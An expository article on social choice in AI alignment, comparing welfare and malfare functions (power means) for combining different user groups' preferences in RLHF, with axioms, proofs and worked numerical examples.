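# Maximising Welfare or Minimising Malfare: How to Combine the Preferences of Different Groups in AI Alignment

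## What does it mean to combine groups' preferences by welfare or by malfare?

A language model with millions of users serves groups who want different things from it. One group may want blunt answers about politics or sex, and another may find the same answers offensive. A developer who trains a single model for both has to decide how much weight to give each group's satisfaction. The developer can score each group by how well the model serves it, combine the scores into a single number with a *welfare function*, and look for the model with the highest number. Alternatively, the developer can score each group by how badly the model serves it, combine those scores with a *malfare function*, and look for the model with the lowest number. The two procedures lead to the same model when there is only one group, but can lead to different models when there are several.

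### How differently groups rate the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured this kind of disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five prompts, each with a model's response. Participants rated each response they saw on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see offensive answers as well as harmless ones. About three people, on average, rated each response, and in 85.3% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

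That figure is a loose measure of conflict between groups, because it counts even a gap between "agree" and "strongly agree", and because much of the disagreement lies inside groups. The researchers measured agreement within six groups (women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters) using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so none of the groups held a single view.

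Better evidence comes from a regression that separates the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher among Black participants than White participants, and 27% higher among conservatives than liberals. The regression tables in the extended version by Ali and colleagues show that these percentages are changes in odds, so the first figure doesn't mean that men's toxicity scores were 18% lower. Politics and ethnicity had no detectable effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had none on ratings of emotional awareness. Two groups may therefore disagree about one quality of a response and agree about another.

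The differences carry over into trained models. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. The shifts are small, and another language model did the scoring, but the copies in each comparison differed only in whose ratings they were trained on.

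### How a single reward model settles the disagreement

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out its standard form. Annotators first see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function r that gives every response a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response z is

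P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for y predicts that 73% of annotators will choose it, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A parameter β controls how strongly this training favours high scores.

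This procedure does not record who made which choice. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer a blunt answer to some question and the other 40% always prefer a gentle one. The reward model fits this split by scoring the blunt answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. It would give the same lead if there were no groups and every annotator chose the blunt answer six times out of ten. The lead fairly summarises everyone's preferences in that second case, but it matches nobody's in the first.

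The last step can then make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time. If β is 10, it gives that answer 98% of the time, so 40% of the population almost never gets the answer it wants.

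As Halpern and colleagues point out, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable where people broadly agree. Where they don't, fitting a single reward aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer sees it that way. In an idealised setting, it ranks responses the same way as the Borda count, an old voting rule. Many deployed pipelines also replace each split of opinion with the majority's choice before fitting.

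Such decisions change the resulting model. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in several ways. Measured toxicity fell relative to the untrained model by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they took the majority's rating, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. There are fewer unanimous cases, so the size of the dataset may explain part of the gap between the last two results. A developer also can't tell from lower average toxicity which groups the model now serves well, and has to score each group separately to find out.

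### Utility, disutility and weights

A *group* is a set of people whose preferences the developer scores together. Its *utility* measures how well the system serves it. Its *disutility*, or *loss*, measures how badly the system serves it, as a nonnegative number where zero means the group is perfectly served. Either number is usually an average over the group's members, such as their mean satisfaction with the system's answers or the share of answers they reject. A welfare function combines the groups' utilities into one number to maximise, and a malfare function combines their disutilities into one number to minimise.

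Each group also has a *weight*, usually its share of the population, and the weights add up to 1. Cousins (2021) defends population weights in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* because they make the result independent of how finely one draws the groups, even though giving large groups more weight may seem unfair. If a developer splits a group into two subgroups that fare equally well, total welfare or malfare stays the same. If every group had equal weight, the split would double the influence of the people in the original group.

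Both welfare and malfare functions assume that scores are comparable across groups, so that a 4 from one group means as much as a 4 from another. Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons are possible. Lionel Robbins argued in 1935 that no empirical test can compare one person's utility with another's, and Abram Bergson introduced the term "social welfare function" in 1938. Anyone who combines groups' scores, in either framing, rejects Robbins's view at least for practical purposes.

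### The power mean

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them, and the most protective way is to look only at the worst-served group. A single formula covers both and everything between. For scores s_i and weights w_i, the *power mean* with exponent p is

M_p(s; w) = (Σ w_i s_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the weighted geometric mean, known as *Nash welfare* when the scores are utilities. It approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity and the highest as p rises towards infinity. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) states that the standard axioms of social choice theory allow only power means, with p ≤ 1 for welfare and p ≥ 1 for malfare.

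Lowering the exponent in welfare, or raising it in malfare, gives the worst-served group more influence, because that group has the lowest utility but the highest disutility. Suppose 60% of the population likes blunt answers and 40% does not. A blunt system, A, gives the two groups utilities of 10 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The weighted average (p = 1) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Lowering the exponent moves the result towards the smaller group's 4. Nash welfare (p = 0) is 6.93, and the power mean at p = −1 is 6.25. An exponent of 2 would instead raise the result to 8.15, closer to the larger group's 10.

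Suppose the developer also considers a second system, B, which softens its answers and gives the groups utilities of 7 and 6. If disutility is the shortfall from 10, the groups' disutilities are 0 and 6 under system A, and 3 and 4 under system B.

| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare (p = 1), highest wins | 7.6 | 6.6 | A |
| Utilitarian malfare (p = 1), lowest wins | 2.4 | 3.4 | A |
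| Egalitarian welfare (lowest utility), highest wins | 4 | 6 | B |
| Egalitarian malfare (highest disutility), lowest wins | 6 | 4 | B |
| Nash welfare (p = 0), highest wins | 6.93 | 6.58 | A |
| Malfare with p = 2, lowest wins | 3.79 | 3.44 | B |

The two *utilitarian* rules, which take plain averages, must agree here because the average shortfall from 10 is 10 minus the average utility. The two *egalitarian* rules, which consider only the worst-served group, must also agree because the group with the lowest utility has the largest shortfall. The choice between the utilitarian and egalitarian outlooks is familiar in moral and political philosophy, and it is the same choice whether one counts benefits or harms.

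The last two rows are attempts at a compromise between the average and the worst case. Both give the smaller group more influence than an average would, and both use an exponent one step away from 1, but Nash welfare favours the blunt system and the malfare function favours the softer one. A developer who wants such a compromise therefore cannot assume that the choice between welfare and malfare is only a matter of notation. A welfare function with p = −1 also puts the softer system, B, ahead by 6.56 to 6.25, so the difference does not show that welfare functions favour majorities and malfare functions favour minorities.

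### Where the word malfare comes from

Cousins, a computer scientist then at Brown University, introduced malfare in 2021 as a measure of overall harm across a population. In a talk that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Cousins described it as "societal suffering", in contrast to the "societal wellbeing" that welfare measures.

Researchers who wanted machine learning systems to treat groups fairly had begun to borrow welfare functions from economics, which require nonnegative utilities. Most supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, instead produces losses, such as a count of mistakes, a squared error, or the cross-entropy that measures how badly predicted probabilities fit the data. Researchers must therefore convert losses into utilities before using a welfare function, and Cousins argues that no conversion is clearly neutral. Malfare avoids the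 conversion by applying the axioms to the losses themselves.

Cousins tested the idea on a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The population was 85% White, and minimising the average loss produced a classifier that did badly for small and marginalised groups. As the exponent rose from 1 towards 32, losses generally rose for the White and Asian groups and fell for the others. The Black group, with almost 10% of the population, gained first. The Native American group, with just under 1% and an even higher loss, gained sharply only at larger exponents. For the smallest groups, however, the gains measured on the training data shrank on new data.

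Cousins does not present malfare as a better concept than welfare. The 2021 paper claims that malfare is "significantly different" from welfare, is equally grounded in the axioms, and suits tasks that already involve minimising a loss. It also argues that malfare is easier to estimate from data, but this is a statistical point and does not settle the moral question. It concedes that other tasks, including reinforcement learning, are more naturally framed as maximising a reward.

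Alignment uses both framings. In RLHF, the developer fits the reward model by minimising a loss and then trains the language model by maximising a reward, so either framing can seem natural. Some researchers convert between them in a single line. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies which people a developer should ask about their preferences when the number of questions is limited. It starts from a loss, the squared error in predicting each person's judgments. It then defines a person's utility as 1 minus the average loss and seeks the allocation of questions that maximises a weighted welfare function. The same losses could have gone straight into a malfare function. How much this choice matters depends on when the two framings lead to different systems and, where they do, which system is fairer to the people it serves.

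## Which axioms single out the admissible welfare and malfare functions?

The power mean is one of many ways to turn several groups' scores into a single number. A developer could also take the median score, or count the groups whose score passes some threshold. To justify the power mean, one lists axioms that a reasonable rule should meet, then proves that no other rule meets them all. Cousins adapted such a list from welfare economics in the 2021 paper that introduced malfare, and replaced some of the axioms with weaker ones two years later in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning*. Seven of the later list's eight axioms are the same for welfare and malfare. The eighth, which concerns fairness, reverses direction between them.

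### The seven shared axioms

Let s be the list of the groups' scores, which are nonnegative utilities or disutilities. Let w be the list of weights, and let M(s; w) be the combined number.

*Strict monotonicity* requires M to rise when one group's score rises and the others stay the same, provided every group's score is above zero. Welfare therefore increases with any group's utility, and malfare increases with any group's disutility.

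*Weighted symmetry* means that reordering the groups together with their weights doesn't change M, so a group's name gives it no influence. *Weighted decomposability* means that M stays the same if a group of weight w_i splits into two equally well-served subgroups with weights αw_i and (1 − α)w_i. The previous section's defence of population weights relies on this property.

*Continuity* means that a small change in scores never makes M jump. A rule that counts the groups above a threshold fails this test.

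*Independence of unconcerned groups* requires that if a group gets the same score from two systems, the ranking of those systems does not depend on what that score is. The median violates this axiom. Suppose one system gives two groups 2 and 9, another gives them 4 and 5, and a third group gets the same score from both. If that score is 1, the medians are 2 and 4, so the second system ranks higher. If it is 10, the medians are 9 and 5, so the first system ranks higher.

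*Scale invariance* means that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether people rate answers out of 10 or out of 100. Cousins uses a stronger form, *multiplicative linearity*, which requires M(αs; w) = αM(s; w), so doubling every score doubles the combined number. *Unit scale* sets M to 1 when every group's score is 1. Together, the last two axioms imply that if every group has a score of 4, the combined number is also 4.

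### From the axioms to the power mean

Of the axioms, independence does the most to narrow the set of admissible functions. It implies that how much one group must gain to make up for another's loss doesn't depend on how the other groups are doing. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that a continuous ranking with this property can be written as a sum, with one term for each group. The proof needs at least three groups, because with only two there are no other groups that could affect the trade-off. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that, in general, independence alone needs three components that can vary finely enough to offset changes in the others, while two are enough with a further assumption, the Thomsen condition.

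A developer with only two groups can still reach the sum by way of decomposability. Suppose the groups have 60% and 40% of the population. The developer can cut them into three pieces and two pieces, each with 20% of the population. There are now five pieces, so Debreu's theorem applies, and symmetry means that the same function f applies to each. The larger group's score enters the sum three times and the smaller group's twice, in proportion to their weights. The result is

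M(s; w) = F(Σ w_i f(s_i))

where f converts each group's score before the addition and F converts the sum back. Both functions are increasing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes the same route from an independence axiom through Debreu's theorem, but uses it to combine one person's scores for many possible goals into a measure of that person's power.

Scale invariance then narrows the choice of f. Consider f(s) = ln(1 + s), which looks like a sensible way to give extra points less value at higher scores. For two groups of equal size, this f ranks scores of 0 and 4 above scores of 1 and 1, because (1 + 0)(1 + 4) = 5 is more than (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. If one multiplies every score by ten, the products become 41 and 121, and the ranking flips. To prevent such reversals, rescaling the scores must do no more than stretch and shift f, since stretching and shifting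 leave the order of the sums alone. Powers have this property because (αs)^p = α^p s^p, and logarithms have it because ln(αs) = ln α + ln s. The Debreu–Gorman theorem states that nothing else does:

f(s) = s^p if p > 0, ln s if p = 0, and −s^p if p < 0

The minus sign in the last case keeps f increasing.

The last step is to find F. When every group has the same score α, the combined number must be α, so F(f(α)) = α and F is the inverse of f. For example, if f squares the scores, F takes a square root, and if f takes logarithms, F is the exponential function. Combining these results gives the power mean, M_p(s; w).

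The choice of F changes the combined number but not the ranking of systems. Welfare economists often leave F out and use the bare sum Σ w_i f(s_i). Cousins prefers the power mean because it keeps the combined number in the same units as the scores. For example, the blunt system from the previous section leaves 60% of people with a disutility of 0 and 40% with a disutility of 6. At p = 10, the bare sum is about 24 million, while the power mean is 5.47, which is directly comparable to the worst-served group's 6.

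### How the transfer principle limits the exponent

So far p could be any number, including values that favour the best-served groups. The *transfer principle*, from the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, excludes those values. It says that a transfer that narrows the gap between two groups, without reversing their order or changing the weighted average, must never lower welfare (for utility) or raise malfare (for disutility). If s_i is the lower score and s_j the higher, the transfer raises s_i by w_j ε and lowers s_j by w_i ε. Each group's change is scaled by the other group's weight because a large group that gives up a little per person can give a small group a lot per person.

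In the running example, the blunt system gives the 60% group a utility of 10 and the 40% group a utility of 4. With ε = 5, the larger group loses 2 points and the smaller gains 3, so their utilities become 8 and 7. The average stays at 7.6. If disutility is the shortfall from 10, the groups' disutilities change from 0 and 6 to 2 and 3.

| Exponent | Welfare before and after | Malfare before and after |
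|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 6.93 → 7.58 | 0 → 2.35 |
| p = 1/2 | 7.28 → 7.59 | 0.96 → 2.38 |
| p = 1 | 7.60 → 7.60 | 2.40 → 2.40 |
| p = 2 | 8.15 → 7.62 | 3.79 → 2.45 |

Welfare should not fall, which excludes p = 2, and malfare should not rise, which excludes p = 0 and p = 1/2. At p = 0, the blunt system's malfare is zero, the best possible score, because one of the two groups has no complaints.

In general, when p is below 1, f flattens out as scores rise, so a point adds more to the sum at a low score than at a high one, and bringing two scores together increases the sum. When p is above 1, f gets steeper and bringing scores together reduces the sum. Since higher welfare and lower malfare are better, the principle leaves p ≤ 1 for welfare and p ≥ 1 for malfare. Only the plain average, at p = 1, belongs to both families.

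*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) does not impose the transfer principle, and its definition of alignment shows why the principle matters. The paper defines an AI agent as aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future social welfare, measured by a power mean of individual utilities. Welfare must count everyone equally and respect unanimous preferences, but without a transfer principle the exponent can take any value up to plus infinity, where welfare equals the utility of the best-off person. Under that exponent, an agent that looked after one person extremely well and neglected everyone else could count as aligned.

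Within the permitted range, the exponent p determines how much a gain for one group counts relative to the same gain for another. From the gradient of the power mean, a small gain for a member of the worse-served group counts (s_high / s_low)^(1 − p) times as much as the same gain for a member of the better-served group, where s_high and s_low are the two groups' utilities. At utilities of 10 and 4, this factor is 1 for the plain average, 2.5 for Nash welfare and 6.25 for p = −1. For malfare, the factor is (higher disutility / lower disutility)^(p − 1). At disutilities of 4 and 3 with p = 2, a small reduction in disutility for a member of the worse-served group therefore counts 1.33 times as much as the same reduction for a member of the other group. The axioms do not determine which factor is right. Cousins accepts this and treats the remaining freedom as a reflection of real differences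 in people's values.

The egalitarian rules fall just outside both families. Maximising the lowest utility violates strict monotonicity, because a gain to a better-off group does not change the lowest utility. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues identify the limit of the welfare family with *leximin*, a rule that compares the worst-off first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. Leximin does respond to gains by better-off groups, but it is not continuous. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, notes that theorists generally admit the egalitarian rules anyway, since they are limits of admissible rules and satisfy most of the same axioms. According to the same paper, an axiom that required them would have to count a transfer to a worse-off group as beneficial however much of it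 is lost on the way, even if one group loses 1,000 points so that a worse-off group can gain one. Few people who accept the ordinary transfer principle would accept this stronger version.

### Weaker and stronger versions of the axioms

In the 2023 revision, Cousins replaces the transfer principle with a weaker one: whenever the best and worst group scores differ, at least one equalising transfer between those groups does no harm. The change addresses critics who might accept that a little redistribution is harmless but deny that this holds all the way to equality. Given the other seven axioms, the weak principle implies the strong one. Those axioms force the rule to be a power mean, and every equalising transfer is harmful if its exponent p is above 1 for welfare or below 1 for malfare. A single harmless transfer rules out those values, and for all remaining values every equalising transfer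 is harmless. Anyone who accepts the weak principle but rejects the strong one must therefore reject one of the other axioms.

Cousins made a similar change to the treatment of weights. The 2021 proof relied on a single condition, weighted additivity, under which M depends only on the total weight at each score. Cousins later judged this condition contrived and showed that symmetry and decomposability are together equivalent to it.

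The 2023 paper also considers optional axioms, which are more open to dispute and narrow the family further.

| Optional axiom | Meaning | Exponents it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity at zero | A gain to any group raises M even when some group has a score of zero | p > 0 |
| Strict weak transfer principle | Some equalising transfer between the highest and lowest scores is a strict improvement | p ≠ 1 |
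| Strict transfer principle | Every gap-narrowing transfer between two groups is a strict improvement | p ≠ 1 and finite |
| Zero barrier | Welfare falls to zero as any group's utility falls to zero | p ≤ 0 |
| Finite ceiling | Welfare stays finite however high one group's utility rises | p < 0 |

Strict monotonicity at zero rules out Nash welfare. If the 40% group has a utility of 0, Nash welfare is 0 whether the other 60% have a utility of 10 or 100. Cousins calls this a form of "minority rule", since no improvement raises welfare until it reaches the group at zero. With p = 1/2, raising the 60% group's utility from 10 to 100 would raise welfare from 3.6 to 36.

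Someone who finds it unacceptable to leave a group with nothing may want the behaviour that this axiom forbids. The zero barrier axiom requires that behaviour, and it holds exactly when p ≤ 0. The two axioms contradict each other, so a developer has to decide whether a group with zero utility should block all credit for gains to other groups. The answer depends heavily on what zero means. Blocking all credit seems extreme if zero means that the system is useless to the group, but it is easier to defend if zero means that the system ruins their lives.

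The finite ceiling is an even stricter condition and holds exactly when p < 0. At p = −1, with the 40% group at a utility of 4, welfare stays below 10 no matter how much the larger group gains. Nash welfare has no such ceiling, although it grows more slowly than the average. The ceiling limits how much what philosophers call a utility monster, a being with an enormous capacity for benefit, can raise welfare. Only Nash welfare satisfies the zero barrier and also grows without limit as any one group's utility does.

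Heidari and colleagues include a strict transfer principle in their basic axioms, which requires that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person increase welfare. This excludes utilitarianism, which the weak version permits, because the plain average does not depend on how utility is distributed.

These optional axioms do little to narrow the choice of a malfare function. Every finite exponent of 1 or more satisfies strict monotonicity at zero, and Cousins states the zero barrier and the finite ceiling only for utility. The remaining optional axioms, the strict transfer principles, exclude p = 1 but allow every larger exponent.

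### The power mean as an average adjusted for inequality

The axioms can seem remote from the way people usually talk about fairness, which is in terms of averages and gaps. An older measure from economics connects the two. Anthony Atkinson proposed an index of inequality in 1970 which, as Cousins shows, one can write with power means as

index = 1 − M_p / M_1

Economists usually label the index by its "inequality aversion", 1 − p. Rearranging gives M_p = M_1 × (1 − index), so power-mean welfare is average utility with a percentage deducted for inequality.

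The blunt system has an average utility of 7.6 and Nash welfare of 6.93, so its index is 0.088. Under Nash welfare, utilities of 10 and 4 are only as good as 6.93 for everyone, so complete equality is worth a cut of up to 8.8% in average utility. The softer system from the previous section, which gives the groups 7 and 6, has an average of 6.6 and an index of 0.003. Its smaller deduction does not make up for its lower average, so the blunt system still ranks higher. At p = −1, the deductions grow to 17.8% for the blunt system and 0.6% for the softer one, which puts the softer system ahead.

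Inequality lowers welfare, but it raises malfare because M_p is above the average when p is above 1. At p = 2, the blunt system's average disutility of 2.4 rises by 58%, to 3.79, while the softer system's 3.4 rises by only 1%. The blunt system's increase is large because the index measures gaps relative to the average, and a six-point gap is large relative to an average disutility of 2.4 but moderate relative to an average utility of 7.6.

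Cousins also uses the index to compare welfare functions with another common approach, maximising average utility subject to a cap on inequality. If the set of available models is rich enough, some cap leads to the same model as a given power mean. A developer who chooses an exponent therefore doesn't need to choose a cap, but must still judge how much inequality to tolerate.

### Is scale invariance a harmless assumption?

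For many kinds of score, scale invariance is just a technicality about units. If the choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale is arbitrary, it should not affect which system a developer deploys. The philosopher Nebel (2024) argues that the strongest plausible scale for welfare is an interpersonal ratio scale, on which one person can be twice as well off as another but the unit is arbitrary. On such a scale, if changing the unit changed the ranking, the new ranking would not reflect any real difference in welfare.

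Some measures of harm, however, have a natural unit, such as the share of a system's answers that a group rejects. Suppose that 60% of users reject none of system A's answers and the other 40% reject 6% of them, while the same two groups reject 3% and 4% of system B's answers. A developer might choose A because these are small annoyances and A has fewer of them overall. If all the rates were ten times higher, at 0% and 60% for A and 30% and 40% for B, the developer might switch to B, because failing one group most of the time is more than a small annoyance. Scale invariance rules out this combination of choices.

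The combination is still coherent. It follows from the rule that minimises Σ w_i (s_i + 10 s_i²), where s_i is the share of rejected answers. At the low rates A scores 0.038 and B scores 0.046, so the rule picks A. At the high rates A scores 1.68 and B scores 1.52, so it picks B. This rule satisfies independence, continuity and the transfer principle for disutility. It belongs to a broader family, the generalised f-means, in which f can be any increasing function. If priority for the worst-served group should depend on how serious the harm is, that is a reason to use this family instead of the power means.

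Others object, conversely, that the axiom assumes too much about measurement. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) distinguishes changing the scale for everyone from changing it separately for each person, as when one reports in dollars and another in euros. Separate changes can alter the utilitarian and egalitarian rankings but not the Nash welfare ranking, because multiplying one group's utilities by ten multiplies every system's Nash welfare by the same factor. A developer who doubts that different groups use a rating scale in the same way therefore has a reason to choose p = 0 that doesn't depend on how much priority the worst-served deserve.

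Ratio scales also require a meaningful zero, which ordinary ratings don't have. On a five-point scale of agreement, a 4 is not twice a 2. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel describes the standard way to construct a ratio scale, which is to compare objects that can be joined together, as when we measure length by laying rods end to end. It is not obvious what we would join together to measure a group's satisfaction with a chatbot. Taking power means of raw survey scores therefore requires a stronger assumption about the data than taking plain averages does.

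### Is independence of unconcerned groups right?

Independence lets developers compare two candidate systems by looking only at the groups whose scores differ. For example, if the systems differ only in how they answer questions about one religion, and most groups score them equally, the developer can ignore those groups' scores. Without independence, the choice could depend on how satisfied those groups are.

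The case against it is that a group's claim to priority may depend on its position relative to other groups as well as on its own score. *Gini-type* rules apply this idea by sorting the groups from worst-served to best-served and giving each rank a fixed weight, with the largest for the worst-served. Cousins defines a welfare version, in which the lowest utility gets the largest weight, and a malfare version, in which the highest disutility does.

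Suppose there are three groups of equal size and the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. System X gives the first two groups utilities of 3 and 9, system Y gives them 5 and 5, and the third group is indifferent between the systems.

| Third group's utility under both systems | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.78 | Y |
| 10 | 5.78 | 5.56 | X |

The third group has no stake in the choice, but its score decides the outcome. When it is at the bottom, the other two groups have weights of 3/9 and 1/9, so the lower-scoring one counts three times as much as the higher-scoring one. When it is at the top, their weights are 5/9 and 3/9, and the ratio falls to 1.67. A defender of rank weights has to explain why a worse-off third group should strengthen the first group's claim against the second. This is hard to explain when the groups are separate audiences for the same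 product. The idea is more plausible when people judge their treatment by comparing it with everyone else's.

Another disadvantage of rank weights for alignment is that, in Cousins's definition, they depend only on a group's position in the ranking. A group with 1% of users therefore gets the same weight as a group with 60% would in that position. The result then depends on how the developer divides users into groups, which is the problem that population weights were meant to solve.

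Gini-type rules also have the advantage of working with negative scores, which power means cannot handle in general. Cousins shows that Gini welfare equals average utility when the developer knows the relative sizes of the groups but not which group has which size, and assumes the least favourable match. This assumption is a reasonable precaution for a developer who knows little about who its users are.

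Cousins finds that only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy the axioms of both families. A hybrid rule that sorts the groups, weights them by rank and then takes a power mean includes both families as special cases, but it has no known axiomatic basis.

Giving up independence also affects the choice between welfare and malfare. Suppose disutility is 10 minus utility, as in the running example. The group with the lowest utility has the highest disutility and receives the same weight in either framing. Gini malfare is therefore 10 minus Gini welfare, and the two always pick the same system. Among power means with finite exponents, only the plain average has this property.

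## Why is minimising malfare not the same as maximising welfare?

Maximising a single quantity f is the same task as minimising −f. When several groups are combined, defining each group's utility as minus its loss makes maximising welfare equivalent to minimising malfare for the plain average and for rules that consider only the worst-served group, but not for any power mean in between.

### Why changing the sign is not enough

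Power means need nonnegative scores. If a developer uses malfare with p = 2 and enters minus each group's utility as its disutility, squaring removes the minus signs. The result equals the p = 2 power mean of the utilities, so minimising it selects the system that serves people worst. Nash welfare has a similar problem if utility is minus the loss. Two equal groups with losses of 1 and 4 have utilities of −1 and −4, whose product is 4 and whose geometric mean is 2. Doubling both losses raises Nash welfare to 4, even though both groups are worse off. With p = 1/2, the formula requires taking the square root of a negative number.

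The usual way to convert a loss into a utility is to choose a constant β at least as large as any possible loss and define utility as β − loss. If the loss is the share of answers that a group rejects, β = 1 is an obvious choice. But Cousins points out that many losses in machine learning have no maximum. The cross-entropy loss on a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is 4.6 if that probability was one in a hundred and 13.8 if it was one in a million. With β = 10, the second example has a negative utility, and for any larger β, some possible model would still produce a negative utility. Even when the loss has a maximum, any β above it keeps utilities positive, and different values can lead to different systems.

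### Opposite verdicts on the same systems

The table compares two pairs of systems that serve two groups of equal size. Here, a group's utility is the share of a system's answers that the group accepts, and its loss is 1 minus its utility. Systems A and B serve both groups fairly well, and C and D serve both badly.

| System | Utilities | Nash welfare (highest wins) | Malfare with p = 2 (lowest wins) |
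|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 and 0.81 | 0.895 | 0.135 |
| B | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.890 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.904 |
| D | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.910 |

In each pair, the developer chooses between a slightly higher average and complete equality. Between A and B, maximising Nash welfare selects the higher average, while minimising malfare selects equality. Between C and D, both choices reverse, so neither framing is more egalitarian in general.

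The reversal comes from the priority each rule gives to the worse-served group, which depends on the exponent and on the ratio between the groups' scores. Under system A the losses are 0.01 and 0.19, so malfare with p = 2 gives a gain to the worse-served group 19 times as much weight as the same gain to the other. Nash welfare depends on the utilities, 0.99 and 0.81, and gives it only 1.2 times as much. Under system C the utilities are 0.19 and 0.01 and the losses are 0.81 and 0.99, so the ratio is 19 for Nash welfare and 1.2 for malfare. The gap between the groups is 18 percentage points under both systems, but its effect depends on its size relative to the utilities in a welfare function and relative to the losses in a malfare function.

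When two groups' utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, average one half, maximising Nash welfare and minimising malfare with p = 2 give the worse-served group the same priority. Minimising malfare gives that group more priority than maximising Nash welfare does if the average is higher, and less if it is lower.

The square of malfare with p = 2 equals the square of the average loss plus the variance of the losses. The variance is 0.0081 under both A and C, and zero under B and D. Moving from B to A cuts the average loss from 0.11 to 0.10, which lowers its square by 0.0021, less than the added variance. Moving from D to C cuts the average loss from 0.91 to 0.90, which lowers its square by 0.0181, more than the added variance. The penalty for inequality is the same in both cases, but the same cut in the average loss reduces squared malfare more when the average loss is high.

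No choice of exponent makes a power-mean welfare function agree with malfare on both comparisons. The exponent must be below about −1.2 to rank B above A, but above about 0.8 to rank C above D.

### The non-equivalence result

Cousins states that, apart from the utilitarian and egalitarian cases, no admissible welfare function ranks systems in the same way as an admissible malfare function when utility is a constant minus the loss. This can be proved by comparing the priority each rule gives the worse-served group. If the two rankings always agreed, these priorities would be equal at every pair of scores. But as the better-served group approaches perfect service and the other group's score stays fixed, the ratio of their losses grows without limit, and so does the priority under malfare for any exponent above 1. The ratio of their utilities stays finite, so the priority under welfare does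 too. The only finite exponent that avoids this conflict is p = 1, where malfare gives no priority and the matching welfare function is also the plain average. The argument does not cover the egalitarian rules, whose exponents are infinite and which do agree, as explained earlier.

The result covers only conversions from losses to utilities that stretch, shift or flip the scale, which are the ones developers use most often. Under other conversions, the two goals can be the same. If a group's utility is the number of questions a system resolves per hour, and its disutility is the number of hours per question, then minimising the average time is the same as maximising the power mean of the speeds with p = −1. Cousins acknowledges that such conversions exist for power means, but sets them aside because they interfere with estimation. A developer usually estimates a group's score by averaging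 over a sample, and applying a curved conversion to that average generally gives a different result from averaging the converted values. For example, if half of a group's members get one question resolved per hour and the other half get four, their average speed of 2.5 questions per hour converts to 0.4 hours per question, but their average time is 0.625 hours.

### What adding a constant does

In the first example, adding the same constant to every loss changes which system has the lower malfare, even though the constant does not favour any group or system. The table shows malfare with the constant subtracted again at the end, so that the figures are comparable.

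| Constant added to every loss | Malfare of A (p = 2), minus the constant | Malfare of B (p = 2), minus the constant | Priority of the worse-served group under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.110 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 1.02 |

The systems tie at 0.3, and A wins at any larger constant. Adding a larger constant leaves the differences between groups unchanged but makes them smaller relative to the losses. With 1 added, the losses under A are 1.01 and 1.19, so their ratio is close to 1. In the last row, malfare is almost exactly the average loss.

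Cousins shows that, at every finite exponent, the power mean minus the constant approaches the plain average as the constant grows. The same is true of utilities. A developer who converts losses to utilities using a very large β, perhaps to make sure that no utility is negative, ends up with a nearly utilitarian rule whatever finite exponent they choose. The two framings converge in this limit only because both stop giving priority to the worse-served group.

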